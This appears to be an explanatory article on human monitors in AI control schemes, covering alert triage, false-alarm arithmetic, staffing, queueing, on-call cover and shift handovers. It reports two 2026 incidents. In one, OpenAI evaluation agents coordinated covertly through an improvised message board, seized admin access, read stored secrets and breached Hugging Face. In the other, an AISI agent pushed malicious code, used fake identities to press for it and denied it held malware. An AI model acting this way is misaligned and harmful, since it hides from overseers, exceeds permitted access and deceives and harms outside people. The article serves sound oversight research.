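# Human Monitors in AI Control: Staffing, Fatigue and Informal Favours

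## What human monitors do in an AI control scheme

AI control is the part of AI safety concerned with measures meant to work even if an AI system is trying to misbehave. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to give a system acceptable aims. An engineer working on control does not assume that alignment has succeeded, and asks how much harm the system could do if it has failed. The system is usually an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use the internet, and that may work for hours on a task such as repairing a program. Agents get limited access and somebody checks a record of what they do, much as a bank does with its own staff.

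Agents produce far more of that record than people could read, so most of the checking falls to an automated monitor. This is software, often another AI model, that scores an agent's actions and raises an alert when a score is high. A human monitor, or reviewer, usually comes last, reading the alert and deciding whether to stop anything. One reason to keep a person there is that automated monitors make mistakes. Another is that an AI model watching a similar model may have the same faults, including, in the worst case, a willingness to let misconduct pass.

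### The path of an alert

Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a failing test in the company's code, and the agent tries to upload a folder of files to a public website. The software logs the command, what the agent had read so far and, in many systems, the reasoning it wrote before acting. The automated monitor checks this log and assigns the upload a severity. If the severity is low, the log goes into storage and probably nobody looks at it. If the severity is high, an alert goes to triage, the step that determines how urgent the alert is and who should see it.

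*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People should review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, and those where confidence is low. The upload is external, and nobody can reverse it once a stranger has copied the files, so it should be passed to a person, which is usually called escalation.

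The reviewer opens the alert, reads the log and tries to work out whether the upload was part of the agent's task. This may require asking the employee who started the agent, and that person may be asleep or in a meeting. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, ask for more investigation, or stop the agent. Stopping it means ending its session (one continuous run on a task) and usually withdrawing the passwords and keys it was using. Someone must then find out what the agent had already done.

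OpenAI runs a system of this kind on its own coding agents. In March 2026 it reported that the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the remainder came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The automated monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. It had access to everything the agent saw and did in a session, including its written reasoning. Other monitors, some of them older models, reviewed the same sessions. Higher-severity cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The company had found agents trying to upload files to the public internet, among other things, but no sabotage or scheming.

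An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 180 actions in the 30 minutes before a case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer then needs more time to read the case and decide. Coverage also depends on which agents are counted. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside reviewers put the share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring at 75% to 94% for OpenAI's strongest models and at 99.2% for its internal Codex agents.

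OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. Activation probes come first and read signals inside the model instead of its text. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow. A person at the end of that chain presumably sees fewer alerts, with more explanation attached to each, than one who works directly from a single monitor. That person also relies on more software to pass along the right cases.

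### Approving, answering and auditing

"Human review" in a control plan can mean any of three jobs, which differ in what the agent does during the review.

When an action needs approval beforehand, the agent pauses and waits for a yes. A correct refusal therefore prevents the harm completely, but the pauses interrupt work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely in its default mode inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and must ask the user before most actions that reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate AI agent, Auto-review, answers these requests in the user's place. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7. After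 four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, though the ratios vary with the kind of work.

In the same snapshot, a user in manual mode, without Auto-review, would have answered 720 requests, about 99% of which should have been approved if Auto-review judged them correctly. Approving requests that often can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without really reading. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode in which the environment enforces no limits. With Auto-review, only three requests remain for the user, and the job is different because the software has already refused them.

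Someone answering live alerts deals with an agent that is still running. Some organisations have staff who watch a queue continuously, while others rely on on-call responders, who do other things but must answer when paged. OpenAI's 30-minute arrangement is an example of this work, and its usefulness depends on how quickly the agent can complete the harm. Half an hour may be soon enough if an agent is gradually weakening a program's security checks, because staff can still undo the edits, but it is too late to stop an upload that takes four seconds.

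An auditor reads records of finished work. Because no agent is waiting, the auditor can think longer about each record and can also look at sessions that raised no alert. Auditing cannot prevent the harm it finds, but staff can use the findings to repair damage, bar an agent from further work or correct the automated monitor. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitoring system.

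### How many alerts are real

Three numbers describe what reaches a reviewer. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. It depends on the agents and their work, so improving the monitor does not change it.

Hit rate and false-alarm rate usually rise together, because a monitor that flags on weaker evidence catches more real problems but also flags more harmless actions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical illustration with human checkers who have lost their usual software. When the checkers accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, their detection of errors rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill. Readers therefore need both rates to judge how well a monitor performs.

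Consider 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. An automated monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. A reviewer faces some 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them, or 0.9%, are real. In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

share of alerts that are real = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

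The result surprises many people, since a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand sounds excellent. It comes from the number of harmless sessions, which outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. Changing one number at a time gives an idea of what matters:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
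| Hit rate raised to 100% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 100 harmful sessions instead of 10 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

Even a perfect hit rate would barely help the reviewer. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, more than a hundred times lower than in the example. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a human monitor, because a reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every harmful session the alerts had flagged.

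The tenth harmful session raised no alert, so the people answering alerts won't see it. Only an audit of the roughly 999,000 unflagged sessions could find it. An auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Choosing the highest-scoring sessions instead improves the odds if the harmful session scored just below the threshold, but not if it scored as low as ordinary work.

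The figure of 10 harmful sessions is an assumption, and real organisations do not know how many they have. In March 2026 OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming, which could mean that there was none, or that it was rare and the monitoring missed it. The alerts did turn up lesser misconduct that the company wanted to know about. But reviewers in that position have never seen a confirmed case of the behaviour that control measures mainly exist to catch.

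### Five assumptions about reviewers

Evaluations of control schemes often treat human review as a limited number of reliable checks. This simplification may matter little when comparing two automated monitors. But using it to describe people at work can require assuming that reviewers are available, accurate, consistent over time, independent of each other, and free of social pressure.

Availability means that someone with the authority to act is there when a case arrives and has time for it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with two guards, pieces of software that decide which agent actions need approval. One escalates five actions a day to its reviewer and the other five hundred. The paper argues that escalating more is not always safer, because reviewers are not always available and reliable, and each escalation uses up some of their attention. Its results come from modelling on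 real scored data, not from experiments with people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses the same concern by calling for a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, and for slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it.

Different steps need different people, so a headcount is also not enough to judge staffing. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle. A control scheme could likewise have plenty of people to read alerts but too few who may order a stop. Absence is also riskier in some jobs than in others, because an agent waits when nobody is there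 to approve its action but carries on when nobody answers a live alert.

Accuracy is the assumption that a reviewer who looks at a harmful case recognises it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) states this mathematically. An AI system proposes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score, and an auditor checks some of them. Let e be 1 if a decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let H be 1 if the auditor checks it and 0 if not. The error that survives is e × (1 − H), which is zero whenever an audit takes place. The aim is to keep surviving errors below a chosen level with as few audits as possible. The model assumes nothing about how errors are distributed, and even allows an adversary to choose them in response to earlier audits, but it does assume that auditors catch every error they check. If they caught only a share h of those errors, the expected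 surviving error would be e × (1 − h × H). With h at 80%, a fifth of all errors would get through even if auditors checked every decision.

A single accuracy figure is of little use unless a monitor's hit rate is the same for the first alert of a shift and the last, and the same after two years in the job as after two months. Tiredness is the obvious threat, but skill can fade too. In the main illustration from Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good automated checker and no routine practice detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% and then 75.0%. Gan and Gan also cite evidence from practice by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI help before and after clinics introduced AI-assisted detection. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths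 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or effort may explain part of the fall.

When a scheme has more than one check, it matters whether the checks fail independently. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful cases will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between. So do a reviewer and the automated monitor, since the reviewer normally sees the monitor's verdict before reaching their own.

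Control schemes assume that reviewers are free from social pressure and decide on the evidence alone, regardless of who started the agent or the consequences of stopping it. This assumption matters most for people who approve actions or answer live alerts, because their refusal immediately halts a colleague's work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations treat the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of control, although pressure can turn review into confirmation. It calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The argument draws on earlier research on automation and does not measure how common such arrangements are. The paper suggests testing reviewers' power directly, for instance by examining how often they escalate, how good their overrides are and whether they were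 able to change an outcome.

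## How staff handled the warnings in two AI incidents of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how AI agents under test had acted against computer systems and people outside the test. AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both organisations had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. They also reported when their staff noticed something wrong and what they did about it, so readers can compare the assumptions in control schemes with how responders actually behaved.

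### OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI intended most of the agents in its training runs and tests to work separately, many of them without internet access. From May, agents in different runs used an internal service that stored software packages as a kind of message board, where they left notes for each other. In July, agents used a message board of this kind to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some staff had seen parts of this behaviour about six weeks before the break-in.

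OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that an internal team observed an agent using the message board in late May. The same team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI did not name the team or explain what it did with the observation.

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and concluded that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Their account was largely correct, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and the agents carried on.

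Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and staff opened a security incident. This time they found signs that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt version running with the known weaknesses fixed, and had reported the main one to the software's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

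The repair to the compromised server seems quick and competent, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The leaders therefore seem to have treated the matter as a security flaw in one piece of software. A software patch could not address the more important problem, which was that agents that should have been working alone had been cooperating for weeks.

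By 8 July the agents had a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they intruded into Hugging Face, and no one at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

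The alert about unusual activity by internal accounts that finally led to a halt came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Staff still did not know of any link to Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they found out on 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found in their investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of its own breach.

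OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used the stronger "should" instead of "could". It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them had contributed to the incident.

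The dates support the stronger wording, since responders had the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in. But stopping that day might not have been enough. Staff took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and agents were communicating again about a day after evaluations restarted. A pause would probably have prevented the break-in only if someone had used it to find out why the agents were cooperating, and had refused to restart until they knew.

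Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, and its account has grown over time. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), covering a 5 August talk by company researchers, reports that the July outage alerted engineers to the problem. OpenAI added the two earlier occasions in the technical report three weeks later. Nextgov also reported that OpenAI "deleted the message board" after the outage, which could suggest that engineers knew what they were deleting. OpenAI described the deletion in the later blog post as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

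No outside investigator has settled these questions. The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July and excludes OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies. The reasoning behind the advice of 27 June remains unpublished.

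### AISI, 25 to 28 July

AISI's evaluation was much smaller, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that went beyond the test. They occurred in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Over the following hours and days, staff searched the full set of runs for anything similar,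 using automated scanning and expert reading.

A one-hour response was good for people who had no warning, but it did little to limit what the agents had already done because the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI wrote that its general monitoring had detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

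People outside AISI prevented the worst outcome. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a software project, refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do less damage. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper showing another person's public warning that the submission contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to support its claim.

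AISI said that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that the safety margin depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Most of the vigilant people did not work for AISI. They had not agreed to serve as a safeguard for its evaluation and presumably did not know that one was under way. An organisation can't train such outsiders or set their hours, and it can't count on another project having an equally careful maintainer.

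AISI also admitted to an error made before any alert. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

### The weekend dates

Several of the important dates fell on a weekend, which makes thin staffing an obvious suspect.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Saturday | OpenAI's on-call staff advise against stopping the evaluation |
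| 4 July | Saturday | The package service fails |
| 5 July | Sunday | An alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident |
| 7 July | Tuesday | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19 July | Sunday | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the runs |
| 25 July | Saturday | Unsanctioned activity begins in AISI's evaluation |
| 28 July | Tuesday | AISI receives an alert and contains the incident |

Neither OpenAI nor AISI blames weekend staffing in its published account, and neither has disclosed how many people were on duty. The timing of two alerts suggests that staffing may have played a part. The first came on 5 July, the day after an outage on a US public holiday, and WIRED notes that OpenAI did not explain the delay. But software raised that alert, so the delay may have come from how the monitoring was set up. The second arrived on 19 July at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where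 OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping runs at 10:37. They may have had to wake up, log on and find someone senior, but OpenAI did not say where they were.

Other facts count against weekend staffing as an explanation. Staff were available on Saturday 27 June and investigated well enough to identify the evaluation and the message board. On Sunday 5 July they took the compromised service offline the same day. The decision to resume took effect on a Tuesday. At AISI the unsanctioned activity continued through Monday 27 July, a working day, and nobody noticed it then either. Researchers may also start long runs before a weekend, which would increase agent activity on Saturdays and Sundays regardless of staffing.

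Weekend staffing could have slowed the response on 19 July even if it did not cause the earlier mistakes. Finding out would require duty rosters and a record of when each person saw each message, which neither organisation has published.

### Four failures, and what more staff would have changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These problems need different remedies, and the two incidents involved at least four failures: there was no purpose-built monitor, staff did not pass on one signal, they misjudged another, and the authority to stop was unclear. More staff might have helped AISI notice its incident sooner and might have shortened OpenAI's response on 19 July. Extra staff would probably have done little about the other failures unless they brought different expertise.

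The lack of a purpose-built monitor affected both organisations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents, and the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. It also matters less than it appears, because responders already had a warning on 27 June and had understood much of it.

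AISI's main problem was the lack of a monitor, which meant that nothing reached its staff until the fourth day. One or two extra people could plausibly have filled the gap by looking through the latest activity from the 122 runs each day, although a single run can produce a very long record. This would not have worked at OpenAI, which needed software to examine millions of runs in its retrospective reviews.

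At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board before the outage, the team that saw it in May and the responders of 27 June, but word of it did not reach the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. When WIRED asked why, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, an earlier response had been possible. One likely reason is that a note from one agent to another does not look like a conventional security breach, so an employee who sees it may not know whom to tell. OpenAI wrote that new forms of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

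Hiring more people would not have solved this and could have made it worse, because a larger staff has more teams that can fail to pass information on. A list of behaviours that employees must always report would have been more useful, and OpenAI is now writing one that includes unauthorised coordination between agents. A written handover might also have helped, since the responders had made their finding only eight days before the leaders needed it.

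The advice of 27 June is the clearest case of staff misjudging a warning. Someone was available, investigated the alert and got the main facts right, so two of the usual assumptions about reviewers in control schemes held that day. But staff underestimated how much those facts mattered. The setting probably made this mistake easier. In ExploitGym, agents are meant to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a port sweep from such a test is less surprising than one from a payroll system. Responders who expect hacking may see an agent that hacks the wrong thing as untidy rather than dangerous.

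A second responder with the same training and expectations could well have given the same advice, but an alignment specialist might have been more worried by the cooperation between agents than by the port sweep. OpenAI's plan reflects this by including alignment, safety, security and post-training teams in such responses (post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). The number of staff matters here mainly because a small rota is unlikely to include all these specialists on a Saturday.

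The responders could also have let the evaluation continue and monitored it more closely. Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked in WIRED why OpenAI was not monitoring the tests long before the breach, if it had signals that agents were attacking the package service. Closer monitoring would have been far less disruptive than a halt, and could have given staff a reason to reconsider before the outage forced them to.

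The evidence that authority was unclear is more indirect. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, but did not say whom they advised, who made the decision, or who approved the restart on 7 July. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that some staff had been unsure. It also now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

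Adding people to a rota does not give them the authority to stop a colleague's experiment, and several responders may each wait for another to decide. Having someone with that authority on every shift might have shortened the five and a half hours on 19 July. But staff may have spent some of that time finding and halting the evaluations, since OpenAI is still building tools to do this across the company. AISI ended its runs within an hour. The team that ran the evaluation did the first review and knew what the agents were supposed to be doing, but it also had far fewer agents to stop than OpenAI.

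## Covering every hour: staffing, queues and handovers

AI agents can work through nights, weekends and public holidays. An organisation that wants a person to read their alerts at any hour must employ several people for each monitoring position, because one full-time employee is at work for only about a fifth of the week.

### The cost of one seat

A seat is a post that somebody fills at every hour. The week has 168 hours. An employee with a 40-hour contract who spends 18% of that time on leave, sickness and training works the remaining 32.8 hours. So

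people per seat = 168 / (40 × (1 − 0.18)) = 168 / 32.8 ≈ 5.1

One seat therefore needs about five people, and three seats need 15.4, so a team of fifteen covering three seats would have to work some overtime.

Fifteen is probably too few in practice. If a colleague covers an hour of breaks in each eight-hour shift, an employee watches for only 28.7 hours a week, so each seat needs 5.9 people. Adding half an hour of overlap for handover briefings at each of the three daily shift changes raises this to 6.2. If staff stay for four years on average, a team of fifteen also loses nearly four people a year. If recruiting and training each replacement takes six months, the team is short of about two people at any given time.

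When alerts are few, headcount depends far more on the hours to cover than on the number of alerts. The earlier example of a million agent sessions produced 1,009 alerts. If these arrive over a month and each takes ten minutes, a reviewer gets about 1.4 an hour and is busy 23% of the time, but the organisation still needs five people to fill the seat around the clock. If the million sessions take place in a single day, 42 alerts arrive each hour, enough to occupy seven reviewers without a pause. Keeping up would require at least eight seats, or about 41 people.

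### Why reviewers need spare time

Suppose twelve alerts arrive in an average hour and each takes ten minutes to review. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, which occupies two reviewers fully. They could keep up only if an alert arrived exactly every five minutes. Real alerts come irregularly, so the reviewers are sometimes idle and sometimes have several alerts at once. They can't save idle minutes for busy periods, so they never make up the lost time.

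The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out how long callers would wait at a telephone exchange, and managers of call centres still use his formula, known as Erlang C. Let n be the number of reviewers and a the number of people the work would occupy fully, here 2. The chance that a new alert finds everyone busy is

C = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + W), where W = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

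and the mean wait, counting the alerts that do not wait at all, is

mean wait = C × handling time / (n − a).

With three reviewers, W is (8/6) × 3 = 4 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. C is therefore 4/9, or 44%, and the mean wait is 0.44 × 10 / 1, about 4.4 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes | Employees needed for round-the-clock cover |
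|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | nearly all, in time | grows without limit | nearly all, in time | 10.2 |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 4.4 minutes | 16% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 0.9 minutes | 2% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.2 minutes | 0.3% | 25.6 |

The fourth reviewer cuts the mean wait from 4.4 minutes to under one, but requires five more employees. A three-person shift can't lose anyone, so the extra reviewer is useful even though a finance department may object that these people will be idle half the time. If each reviewer misses 3% of shifts without notice, somebody is absent from about 9% of three-person shifts, or nearly two of the 21 eight-hour shifts in a week. The remaining two reviewers then fall behind. If they start with no backlog, they would typically have about ten alerts waiting after eight hours, and a new alert would wait around 50 minutes. OpenAI said people reviewed its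 higher-severity cases within 30 minutes.

A busier day has a similar effect. If alerts increase by only a quarter, from twelve an hour to fifteen, the mean wait with three reviewers more than triples, from 4.4 minutes to 14.

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently and that any reviewer can take any alert, but neither is quite true of AI agents. A fault in a widely used tool could make hundreds of agents do the same odd thing within minutes, and some alerts need a specialist. Real waits are therefore likely to be longer than the formula predicts, at least for ordinary alerts. Serious alerts can go to the front of the queue if the automated monitor has flagged them as serious.

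### How security teams staff the night

Companies already face this problem in computer security. Many have a security operations centre (SOC), which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The best recent figures on staffing come from annual surveys by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Security companies sponsor the surveys, and the respondents are professionals who chose to answer.

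*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Asked how many people it takes to run one, respondents most often said ten full-time equivalents. Ten people working 32.8 hours each supply 328 hours a week, enough to fill just under two seats around the clock if they did nothing but watch. But they also respond to incidents, study threats and maintain the software, so a typical SOC that operates 24 hours a day probably has one person watching at night, or nobody on site.

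Outside firms fill part of the gap. In the 2025 survey, 183 of the 443 respondents who answered a question about alert triage said that an outside provider did some or all of it. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that organisations often outsource monitoring only for the off-hours, or use a provider as a first line that passes serious cases to internal staff. Outsourcing can shorten waits because it pools staff. If two separate teams of three each receive twelve alerts an hour, the mean wait is 4.4 minutes, but it falls to 1.4 minutes if a single team of six handles all 24. A provider with many customers gets this benefit on a larger scale. However, its staff know much less about each customer and would struggle to tell whether an AI agent's upload was part of the task an employee had given it.

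Large organisations can also "follow the sun", with offices in different time zones each covering their own daytime. This still takes about five people per seat, but nobody has to work at night. It was the third most common arrangement in the 2026 survey.

Hiring more people is difficult even for organisations that want to. Lack of skilled staff was again the most-cited operational challenge in 2026, although only 14% of the 444 respondents chose it. Of those respondents, 32% said management paid close attention to hiring and retaining SOC staff, compared with 59% of the 69 senior security executives who answered a separate questionnaire. The executives also named headcount limits and hiring freezes among the main obstacles to funding their priorities. An AI company that plans a round-the-clock team of reviewers will recruit from the same small pool.

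### Are the off-hours more dangerous?

Attackers seem to prefer times when offices are empty. The most detailed figures come from Sophos, which sells round-the-clock monitoring and so has an interest in the answer. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that its response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers released 88.1% of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) outside 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, and did 78.9% of their data theft in the same off-hours.

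Those off-hours make up 70% of the week, so the first figure is less dramatic than it looks. Per hour, a ransomware release was about three times as likely in the off-hours as in business hours, and data theft about 1.6 times as likely. The ransomware cases were spread almost evenly across the days of the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, so night seems to matter more than the weekend. In a longer series of 321 attacks with a known starting time, 37.1% began between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the share expected if attacks were spread evenly through the day.

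Sophos selected these cases from its own customers, and 84% involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Companies that stop night-time attacks themselves would not need to call Sophos, so the sample may exaggerate the pattern. Sophos also found that attackers spent a median of two days inside the networks of customers with its monitoring service, compared with five days in cases that came to its incident-response service, but the two groups probably differ in other ways too. In the study's press release, Sophos (2026) recommends round-the-clock monitoring through a service of the kind it sells, "or equivalent capabilities".

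If AI agents work at a steady rate all week, 70% of their activity and about 70% of their alerts will fall outside business hours. That is a reason for night cover whether or not agents would deliberately choose when to misbehave.

### Watching continuously or paging someone

The main alternative to a staffed night shift is an on-call responder who sleeps at home until paged. Many security teams already work similarly. In the 2025 survey, 48% of respondents said their organisation used internal staff who respond to incidents as an ad hoc duty.

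On-call cover is much cheaper than keeping a seat filled at all hours, which takes 5.1 people. Staffing one seat for the 50 business hours of the week takes about 1.5 people. Suppose colleagues take turns on call for the rest of the week, a page wakes someone one night in three, and that person takes the next morning off. The lost mornings add up to about 61 working days a year, or 0.3 of an employee, which brings the total to 1.8 people plus an on-call allowance.

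These savings depend on pages being rare. At 1.4 alerts an hour, an on-call responder would receive about eleven in an eight-hour night, and would effectively be working a night shift after a full day at the office. The organisation would have to page only for the most severe alerts and leave the rest until morning. False pages also disrupt sleep as much as real ones, and someone who has just woken is more likely to make a mistake.

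Response is also slower. If the responder needs 15 minutes to wake, find a laptop and log on, and ten more to read the case, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken 150 further actions before anyone decides what to do. A lone reviewer on a quiet night shift, with a mean wait of three minutes, would decide after about 13 minutes, or 78 actions. Continuous watching roughly halves the delay in this example. It makes more difference when paging fails, such as when the responder sleeps through the alert. If the software pages a second person after 15 minutes without an answer, the decision comes after 40 minutes, and much later if that person must find somebody with the authority to stop a run.

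Neither arrangement is fast enough to prevent harm that an agent can complete in seconds. One remedy is a fail-closed default, under which the software pauses the agent as soon as it raises a severe alert, and the agent resumes only if the responder confirms that it is safe. A slow response then leaves the agent idle instead of giving it longer to do damage. On-call cover looks much more reasonable with such a rule, although most of the pauses will interrupt harmless work, and employees will complain when their overnight jobs stop.

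A sensible compromise for a company that runs many agents would be to staff the hours when alerts are most frequent. At other times, the company would page someone for severe alerts, and the software would pause the agents involved until someone answers. A company whose agents control something it cannot safely pause, such as a live payment system, has a stronger reason to pay for the full five people.

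### What reviewers lose between shifts

Round-the-clock cover with eight-hour shifts means three handovers a day. Reviewers leave with a good deal of information that is not in the log. For example, they may suspect an agent that has not yet done anything wrong, or be waiting for an employee who promised to call back and explain an odd command. An agent's session can also last longer than a shift. If the agent does something slightly strange every few hours, each reviewer may see only one incident and reasonably dismiss it.

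Hospitals have studied handovers more closely than most employers. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the handover to the night shift as especially risky because the night doctor is responsible for more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues. A night reviewer of AI agents is likely to be in a similar position.

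In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a structured handover for junior doctors in nine hospitals. The doctors learned a fixed order called I-PASS: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the actions to take, what might happen next, and a synthesis in which the person taking over repeats the main points. The hospitals also trained staff in communication, had senior doctors observe handovers and ran a campaign to keep the habit going.

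Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026), a summary by a company's research team, reports that across 10,740 admissions, errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and cases of preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers did not become significantly longer (2.5 minutes per patient, against 2.4 before), so the benefit did not come from talking for longer.

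The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without random assignment or a control group, so other improvements over the period could explain part of the fall. It also tested the whole package, so the effect of the fixed order alone is unknown. Later evidence is more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine elements of quality were still better after 18 months, but there was no significant difference in readmissions or in complications such as urinary tract infections. Better notes may have had little effect on those outcomes, many of which depend on other things.

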